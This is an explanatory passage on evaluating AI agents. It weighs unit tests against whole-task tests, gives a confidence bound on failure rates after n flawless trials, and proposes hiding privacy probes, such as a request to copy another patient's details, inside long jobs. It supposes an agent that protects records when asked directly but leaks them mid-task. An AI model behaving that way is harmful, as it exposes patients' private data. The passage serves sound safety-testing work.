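Dropping unit tests is reasonable when whole tasks are plentiful and easy to mark, and the buyer only wants to know how often an agent succeeds. It also makes sense when every agent scores near 100% on the unit tests. The buyer loses an early explanation of failures, but can run a unit test later to look for one.

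### When one weak part could cause harm

Minimum scores matter most when a single failure could be serious. Suppose an agent never reveals a patient's records to the wrong person in n independent tests. The highest failure rate that is consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 12 perfect jobs, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. It could be as high as 0.7% after 400, and about 0.1% after 3,000. A tester may be able to ask 3,000 short questions about privacy but could hardly run 3,000 whole jobs. High scores elsewhere should not make up for a bad result on the privacy questions.

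An agent might protect patient records when a question is obviously about privacy but fail to do so in the middle of a long job. A good safety test would therefore also hide some privacy cases in the whole tasks. For example, halfway through a long job building a new booking page, a message might ask the agent to copy another patient's details into the page. The short questions measure precisely how often the skill fails when tested alone, and the hidden cases help show whether the agent also applies it during longer work.

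Approval for medical work should require good results on both the critical unit tests and the whole tasks. For a dangerous ability, though, a high enough score on either kind should trigger further investigation or stronger safeguards, because a person may do the part the system can't. This will cause some false alarms, so the developer needs a way to investigate them, such as a test against active defenders.
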